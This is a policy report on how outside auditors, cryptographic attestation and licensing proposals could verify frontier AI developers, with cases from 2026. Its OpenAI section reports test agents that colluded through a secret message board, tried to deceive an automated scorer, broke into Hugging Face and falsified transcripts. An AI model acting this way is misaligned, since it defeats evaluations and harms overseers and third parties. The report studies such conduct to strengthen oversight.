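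Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected the findings. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. The committee has authority over the company but is still part of OpenAI's own structure.

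OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also let the company ask them to delay publication while it fixes a problem, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers commonly accept such delays, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. When a finding concerns whether a model is safe to release, the length of the delay matters more than the right to ask for one, because a long delay could make the report useless.

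Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme as a voluntary step by OpenAI but finds that it falls short of Altman's September promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than an audit, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

At both companies, the assessors' main power is to publish. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

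### What redaction leaves for the reader

A developer's right to redact an audit can matter as much as the right to veto it. In October 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report under older terms, which let Anthropic block the review or remove any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic removed nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions.

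Two weeks later, in a more sensitive assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because some researchers fear that AI systems will soon improve their successors faster than people can oversee them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which is much broader than the preset categories for redaction it had announced three weeks earlier.

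Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, since rivals could learn from a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research. But METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement about evidence that even the people who saw it found hard to interpret. METR reduced the problem by listing the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

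The access still produced information that the public would not otherwise have had. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

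An assessor could publish a cryptographic commitment to the full report alongside the redacted version. A court or regulator that obtained the full text years later could then confirm that nobody had altered it. This needs no new technology, but it wouldn't help readers judge the evidence today.

### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed example of what auditors can learn when given access comes from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

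OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the flaw couldn't be used that way. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some of those with impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task.

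The agents expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, although OpenAI had never built such a check. Rather than simply submit the flag, hundreds of them worked together on ways to deceive the scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

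The investigators needed repeated access to learn this much. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they asked how it had put the data together and what was missing. On the third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was part of an agent's name. An auditor who had received only one batch of files by email would probably not have caught that mistake.

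OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the engagement. It allowed METR to quote only 30 excerpts of the agents' reasoning word for word, although METR's private report contained more than 100. METR says the published report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions. Because there was so much data, the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

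If OpenAI's systems had committed to the agents' transcripts by publishing a Merkle root of them every hour, METR could have checked that it had received every transcript in the original set and that nobody had edited one since. But some agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and METR found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A Merkle root wouldn't have exposed these, because the false entries would already have been in the transcripts when it was computed. To prevent them, OpenAI would need to record commands somewhere that the agents couldn't reach.

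According to The Decoder, METR had already called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

### When employees talk to auditors

An auditor with good documents still depends on employees who are willing to explain them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told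 the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to control who sends model weights or trade secrets outside, but a rule written for that purpose can also make employees afraid to answer an auditor's questions. OpenAI's new protocols at least make the permitted channels clearer, though they also give the company a say over information from employees. Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects OpenAI against rumours, and Apollo may report a refusal to confirm, so OpenAI can't silence it completely. But an employee with an awkward fact to share would know that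 Apollo might have to ask the company about it.

### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, because it could lose the next contract if its report is harsh. One response is to refuse payment. METR took no fee for its investigation at OpenAI, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, though both accept free computing. METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's credits. Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and not depend on it financially or operationally.

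An assessor that refuses fees but works by invitation still depends on the company, because it needs to be invited back. When METR's investigators drafted and edited its OpenAI report, they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents. METR acknowledges that this influenced their judgement, though they stand by their conclusions. Gyges adds that METR has close social ties to AI companies, which METR discloses, and that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

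METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In May, a review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, and METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The November finding about the early-warning threshold was also unwelcome. But both findings concerned risks that METR considered low or moderate in practice, and neither forced Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model, which would be a harder test of METR's independence.

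Evidence from another industry suggests that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make their reports much more truthful. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

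AI companies could pay into a similar fund without choosing who audits them. Repeating the measurements would be harder. A second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive, and only a few organisations have staff who can do the work. Random assignment would help less than it did in Gujarat if there were only three or four auditors and they all had friends at the same companies.

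### Auditors with government approval

Embedded assessors have no official status. Two US proposals, the draft Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would use independent verification organisations, which are government-approved private auditors that check AI developers against set requirements. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a similar system in which governments set the outcomes they want and require companies to buy oversight from approved private regulators. These regulators would compete to find better methods.

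If a government can withdraw an auditor's approval after a careless audit, the auditor has a reason to be strict even when it might lose a client. But the government needs enough expertise to recognise a careless audit, which is difficult if private auditors have hired most of the specialists. If companies can choose among approved auditors, the most lenient one may win the most business, as apparently happened in Gujarat.

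An auditor who has to confirm only that a company has a written safety policy can finish quickly and will rarely find a problem. Checking whether staff followed the policy requires the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic, and checking whether the policy works requires experiments. Each check costs more than the last and leaves more room for disagreement, so a company would have more reason to challenge an unfavourable result.

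Audits can also be too infrequent. If an auditor visits once a year, a model that a company starts using the day after a visit could go unexamined for almost 12 months. The agents at OpenAI set up their message board on 8 July and were attacking Hugging Face by 11 July, so even monthly visits would probably have been too late to stop them. Periodic audits are better suited to checking whether a company has complete logs and working monitors, which have to catch incidents as they happen.

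### Was the tested model the one the public uses?

Even a thorough audit can lose its value after the auditor leaves. A company might test a cautious version of a model and release a more obliging one, or compress the model to save money without repeating the tests. Cryptography can connect the test to the product in four steps:

1. The developer commits to the exact system it wants tested, and the auditor commits to the questions and the scoring program.
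2. The test runs inside a trusted execution environment, or the developer produces a zero-knowledge proof that it ran correctly.
3. The auditor signs a statement that links the commitments to the score.
4. When the model goes into service, each server attests to the hash of the system it has loaded, and a customer or regulator compares this with the signed statement.

The weights alone are not enough for the first step, because a company can change a model's behaviour with different standing instructions or a weaker filter. The commitment would have to cover all of these:

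system hash = H( root(weights) ‖ H(instructions) ‖ H(filters) ‖ H(settings) )

signed result = Sign( system hash ‖ H(questions) ‖ H(scoring program) ‖ score )

Here ‖ again joins pieces of data, and Sign is the auditor's digital signature. Even correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would change the system hash, so companies that update their products every week would need either frequent retesting or an agreed list of changes that don't require it.

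Researchers have built prototypes of both versions. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South and colleagues, 2024) uses ezkl, a tool that converts a neural network into a form suitable for zero-knowledge proofs. It produces a certificate showing that a model with fixed, secret weights reached a stated score on public test data. Public data is a drawback for safety tests, since a developer could train the model on the questions, and some questions about weapons are too dangerous to publish. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) instead uses trusted execution environments, which can hide the model from the auditor and the questions from the developer. Its prototype ran standard tests on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

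Zero-knowledge proofs of large models are still slow. A language model can process a finished question and answer in a single pass, so at zkLLM's speed of about 15 minutes a pass, proving a test of 500 short answers would take about:

500 × 15 minutes = 125 hours

That is a little over five days, which might be acceptable before a major release. But that speed is for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, and an agent working on a task like those in ExploitGym produces far more text than a short answer. A trusted execution environment adds much less delay, but because it is at risk of physical attacks, the audit is more convincing when run on an independent cloud company's machines than on the developer's own.

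The auditor could save time by having the developer commit to all 500 answers and then prove a random 30 of them, which would take seven and a half hours. If the developer had falsified 50 answers, the auditor would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one. But a developer just over the limit needs to falsify only a few. If the model had answered 30 dangerous questions, or 6%, the developer could get below the 5% limit by replacing six answers with refusals. Thirty random checks would have less than a one-in-three chance of finding any of those six, so proving every answer is safer when a test has a pass mark.

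These checks prove that somebody ran a particular test on a particular system and got a particular score, but not that the test was good. Suppose a model refuses all 500 dangerous questions in a test, and the questions are a fair sample of the dangerous questions users might ask. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. The result is consistent with up to about 6,000 failures per million such questions. The true number could be higher if the sample isn't fair or the model detects that it is being tested.

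The scoring program can also be wrong. In ExploitGym, the agents could have submitted the flags they had worked out and received full marks for tasks that were impossible to solve. A zero-knowledge proof of those scores would have been valid. People discovered what the agents had done only by reading the transcripts.

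## What would a licensing regime for frontier AI require?

An auditor who finds a serious problem at an AI company can publish the finding, but a licensing authority could block the release of the company's model. The designers of a licensing system must decide which models need permission and at what stage, what the developer must show, who judges the evidence and by when, and how a company can appeal a decision or lose its licence. Most of the detailed proposals come from the United States, where Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

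### Where the idea came from

Licensing became a serious proposal in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that governments needed a process for writing safety standards, a system of registration and reporting, and a way to make developers comply. Governments could enforce compliance through a supervisory authority that punishes violations, or by requiring licences to deploy a frontier model and possibly to develop one. The paper's 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

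That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for a US AI law. Companies that built advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have had to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit licence applicants. Licensed companies would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents.

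Many advocates of licensing modelled it on drug approval. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, told Congress in 2023 that AI needed a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may be sold in the United States. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. The regulator makes a company test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. It needs both the test results, as a basis for refusing, and the power to refuse, since otherwise it could only give advice.

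### Which models would need permission?

Training compute is the usual trigger for a licensing requirement. Two Senate bills set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The first is the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), by Mitt Romney, Jack Reed and three others. The second is a later bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

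A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, after two years a company could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with 2.5 × 10²⁵, and wouldn't need permission. Romney's bill required the Commerce Department to consider changes at least every two years and recommend them to Congress. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition at any time, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. Requiring a resolution keeps the decision with elected politicians, who might take years to make it.

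A trigger based on capability is more closely tied to the actual danger. Under *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy plan, federal agencies would publish hazard levels for AI within six months, with safeguards for each level, much as the US government already classifies nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. But nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists, so a capability trigger can't determine who needs permission to train. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with compute and refining the definition as developers learned which models were dangerous.

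### Licensing the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed another trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published in 2025 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. They would regulate companies that spend a very large amount, such as $1 billion a year, on AI research and development, and would look at how each company behaves as a whole. Annual spending covers experiments, reinforcement learning and unreleased models, so a developer couldn't avoid the rules by splitting up a training run. Company-wide duties can also address problems that a licence for one model might miss, such as the theft of research secrets.

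Banking works similarly. A regulator authorises a bank and then supervises it, but doesn't approve each loan. A licensed AI company could release routine updates without applying every time. But suspending a company's licence is much harsher than refusing one model, so an authority might hesitate to do it.

A spending threshold also misses small companies, which might train a dangerous model cheaply on a larger model's answers, or download an open model and remove its safeguards. Lawmakers would also have to define spending. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a House bill, counts money that a company spends on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company treats the expense in its accounts. Accountants, however, already know how to audit such a figure.

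### Training, internal use or release?

Release is the easiest stage to regulate, because a company can hardly sell a model in secret. But by then the company may have been using the model internally for months. Both Senate bills define deployment as giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody, so a ban on deployment wouldn't cover internal use. A licence for release wouldn't have covered one of the OpenAI models behind the July attack on Hugging Face, which was still unreleased according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

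Requiring permission for internal use would close this gap, but engineers run unfinished models all the time, so the authority would have to define when testing becomes use. If developers needed permission to train a model, the authority would have no model to test yet and could judge only the developer's plans, including its security and how much compute it intends to use.

The authority would also have to find out who was training large models. Romney's bill defined the data centres of interest as those with a top speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a centre would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed, or 23 days at half speed. An authority that relied on monthly reports might therefore learn of a run only after it had finished.

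A developer could instead need permission at each stage, as a drug company does. Early drug trials test for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers, and later ones measure safety and benefit in patients. An AI authority might first approve a training run based on its security, then allow limited internal use after initial tests, and finally decide whether to permit release.

### What would the applicant have to show?

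Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the Department of Energy the most access. On request, a developer would have to hand over its code, training data, weights and details of how it trained the model. The department would run standardised, classified tests, including attempts by skilled attackers to get round the model's safeguards. Anyone who released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

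However, the bill doesn't require models to pass the tests. A company that took part and supplied what the department asked for could release its model whatever the results. This isn't approval regulation by Carpenter and Ezell's definition, although it could lead to it. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including licensing requirements. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes the bill partly for that reason.

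Setting a pass mark would require tests that people trust. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. The same problem would be more serious under a licensing law, because a bad test could keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one through.

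### Who decides, and how quickly?

The proposals name different authorities. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Romney wanted a new office in the Commerce Department, which already employs AI safety researchers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could hire experts more easily than a government department, but the companies it tested might have a large say in how it worked.

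If the licensing authority has a deadline for reviewing a model, the rules need to say what happens when it passes without a decision. Automatic approval will let models through unexamined when the authority is short-staffed, while automatic refusal means the authority can hold a model back indefinitely without giving a reason. The FDA usually aims to review a new drug in about ten months, and AI companies often replace their best model sooner than that.

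Appeals raise a similar question, because if a case takes a year, the model may be outdated by the time the company wins the right to release it. The judges would also need to see the evidence, which is difficult if the tests are classified. Letting the company release the model while the case continues would avoid the delay but defeat the purpose of the licence.

Withdrawing permission is simple when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the company can switch it off. It is much less effective once people have downloaded the weights. An authority would therefore have good reason to demand stronger evidence before an open release than before one it could reverse.

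### Licences and stop orders

Several bills from 2026 would let the government stop a model without making anyone apply for permission first. Under this approach, a model stays on the market until officials notice a danger and can justify stopping it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would authorize stop orders. Roll Call reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company that ignored the order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, and one without a working kill switch up to $2 million. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

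A Senate draft is closer to licensing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, wanted to give AI developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the draft, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

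| Proposal | Main federal power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Romney and Reed's bill, December 2024 | A Commerce Department office reviews models before deployment | Lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | The Energy Department tests models, and nobody may release one without taking part | Not passed; sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
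| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Homeland Security orders shutdowns in emergencies | Introduced, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A Commerce Department official approves private auditors and receives incident reports | Revised summary published on 19 November, with full text to follow |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | The government blocks releases it judges unsafe | Not passed; no published text by mid-September |
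| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | The government fines violators and stops models that pose an immediate danger | Outline published on 19 November, with text to follow |

The two House plans of November take different approaches. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the original FRONTIER Act in July. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a new under secretary of commerce would approve independent verification organisations rather than models, and would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, wanted to add containment rules after the Hugging Face attack and hoped for a committee vote in September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER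 Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in committee that month, and Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of the revised version in November.

The SAFE AI Act, from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), it would also let states pass stronger laws, whereas the Senate draft would override state AI laws. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

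### Why approval works for medicines

According to Carpenter and Ezell, drug approval depends first on a defined product. A company applies to sell a particular molecule, which is the same in every trial, so the regulator can pool results from thousands of patients. Regulators also know most of what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have well-established ways to measure the damage.

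Controlled trials turn those measurements into evidence. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 similar patients take a placebo. If 30 people on the drug and 10 on the placebo suffer liver damage, chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one trial in 500. The regulator can then weigh an extra risk of about two percentage points against the drug's benefits.

Drugs are also difficult to develop in secret. In the United States, companies must register a drug before testing it on people. Hospitals and outside scientists take part in the trials, and insurers rarely pay for unapproved treatments. Companies also want the regulator's goodwill, because much of their future profit will come from drugs that still need approval. They therefore run more tests than they otherwise would and follow the regulator's preferred methods.

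### Where AI fits badly

An AI model is easier to change after approval than a drug is. Its developer or a customer can train it further or connect it to new tools, and either change can make it more dangerous. The licensing authority would have to decide which changes require a new licence and whether the old test results still apply. The company that deploys a model may not have built it, and may know too little about it to test it properly.

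The harms are also harder to measure. The worst ones have never happened, so nobody can count them in a trial, and there may be some that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety tests with the financial stress tests done before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Suppose releasing a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Considering only these two figures, a licensing authority should refuse a license if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 1%. One expert who estimates 0.5% and another who estimates 2% would reach opposite decisions, and no existing test could show which was right.

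Even refusing approval may not remove the danger, because someone can steal an unreleased model and run it, whereas an abandoned drug goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether large training runs, or the data centres themselves, should need approval too.

Enforcement would take many more people than AI regulators now have. For comparison, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even the FDA has trouble enforcing commitments once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies. An AI authority that granted licences in return for promises of later testing could expect similar trouble.

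### What could carry over

Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. For most medicines, US law began with a 1906 act that let the government inspect drugs and remove them after they went on sale, but not refuse them in advance. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, after advances in pharmacology and statistics had made such proof practical.

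AI regulation could develop similarly. Registration and incident reports would show which harms occur and which tests predict them, and governments could later add a power to refuse licences. AI regulators might also borrow surrogate endpoints from medicine. These are early measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about. Cancer researchers measure whether a tumour shrinks because waiting to see who survives takes much longer. An AI authority might measure whether a model can complete one difficult step in making a weapon. However, cancer researchers can check tumour shrinkage against survival records, while an AI authority would have no record of catastrophes to check its measure against.

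Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that strict rules must lose out to lax ones abroad. European countries long had looser drug rules than the United States, but they moved towards the American approach. Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning from experience has a serious drawback, because the world might not recover easily from the worst AI accidents. Crises helped bring about the drug laws, but waiting for a crisis is a poor plan for AI because the first one could be the worst.

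### The arguments over licensing

The main attraction of licensing is that it applies before anyone is harmed. A court can award damages after an accident, but they are little use if the accident kills thousands of people or the company can't pay. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the model best and profits from releasing it. It is also legally clear, because releasing a model without a licence would be an offence in itself, whereas to enforce a duty of care the government would have to show that the company had been careless.

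Critics reply that the authority would know less than the companies it judged and would either approve models too easily or refuse them out of caution. Romney's bill tried to address this by letting the new office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules and borrow staff from other agencies, but that is a small team compared with the staff of even one large developer. A better answer is that the power to refuse can draw information out of companies, as it does with drugs, because a company that wants a quick decision has a reason to explain its product well. This works only if the authority can recognise a misleading application.

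Licensing could also protect the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand long delays. A high compute threshold would exempt most start-ups, but not one trying to catch up with the leaders. Carpenter and Ezell add that approval may work best in an industry with only a few large companies, because a regulator can keep track of them. But the leading developers don't all seem to want strict rules. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a leaked draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim thinks the draft could even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. This is some evidence against the idea that big companies see strict regulation as good for them, but it also shows how early they try to shape the rules.

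The objection that thresholds go out of date is largely correct, but each remedy has a drawback. Letting officials change the threshold would be quicker than waiting for Congress, but it would give them more power over who needs permission. A threshold based on company spending should go out of date more slowly, but it misses small developers.

The hardest objection to answer is that officials could use licensing for political ends. People use AI models to find information and express opinions, so an official who can delay a model's release can pressure the developer to change the model's answers. The same official could favour a friendly company by processing its application first. Written criteria, deadlines and access to the courts would help, but a company that needs another licence next year may not want to sue.

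A narrow list of risks would limit this discretion more reliably. Romney's bill covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of an "adverse AI incident" also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Under a licensing law with that definition, an official could find grounds to refuse almost any successful model. A drawback of the narrower list is that it omits the possibility that a model escapes its developer's control.

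### What the authority would need to know

Most licence conditions concern what happens inside the company. To enforce them, the authority would need the same evidence that verifiable governance is meant to supply.

| Licence condition | What the authority must establish | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| The training run stays below 10²⁶ FLOP | The declared run is the one that took place, and the company's other chips weren't adding to it | Operation counts from chips, checks of random training steps, and an account of the remaining chip-hours |
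| The model passed an agreed safety test | The score belongs to this model, and the company didn't leave out failed attempts | A signed result linked to the model's hash, and full test logs |
| The public gets the version that passed | The company's servers run the approved system | Attestation from each server |
| Staff don't use the model before approval | Nobody has run it outside the permitted tests | Tamper-resistant logs, and inspectors who can talk to employees |

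Romney's proposed office or the Department of Energy would face the same questions METR does. Even direct access to the weights, which Hawley and Blumenthal would require, wouldn't show that customers get the same model. Carpenter and Ezell describe a related case, in which a regulator makes a well-informed decision about the original model but never sees a modified one.

A licensing authority that opened in 2027 would have to rely mainly on inspectors, company records and cloud bills, because secure chip counts and proofs of full training runs are still years away. But unlike today's outside assessors, it could refuse a licence to any company that didn't supply the evidence. That would give developers and chip makers a strong commercial reason to build the tools for counting chips securely and proving training runs.

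## How has government approval before release worked in practice?

Officials in both the United States and China have decided when the public could use particular models, although neither country licenses frontier models under a safety law with published tests and a clear right of appeal. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, and OpenAI limited the launch of a model at the government's request. China's system is older and more routine. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their chatbots with the internet regulator before offering them to the public.

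### The executive order of 2 June

The American case began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review for "covered frontier models".

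The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to qualify. Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days because the trusted partners receive the model first.

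The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". An article on Just Security, a website about national security law, argued that the president could lawfully create such a system only by relying on an existing law, which the order didn't do, or by asking Congress for a new one. But the order left agencies' existing powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports. Under a separate clause, the order creates no rights that developers could enforce in court.

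The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a major developer could decline to take part, that the secret threshold might be too narrow, and that 30 days might not be long enough to find a model's dangers. Government systems holding details of unreleased models could also attract hackers.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the version for the general public, has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

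At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and Anthropic could face criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply (News Times, 2026, reprinting a Bloomberg report). The rule also applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Kahn, 2026, in Fortune).

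Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, although the rule was about foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the rule as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Six days later, a letter to Lutnick from Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), called it a significant new use of those powers that raised questions for the rest of the AI industry.

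That evening, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. It understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to bypass a model's safeguards. The government had described the evidence only verbally. According to Anthropic, the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that such a narrow weakness shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

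The government's side is known mainly from press reports and short statements. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's claim that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic "failed to respond seriously". Cyber Security News (2026) adds that NSA reviewers shared the concerns and that officials feared the models could be diverted to the wrong users. This account implies that Anthropic had some warning before the letter arrived, but the public statements don't show how much.

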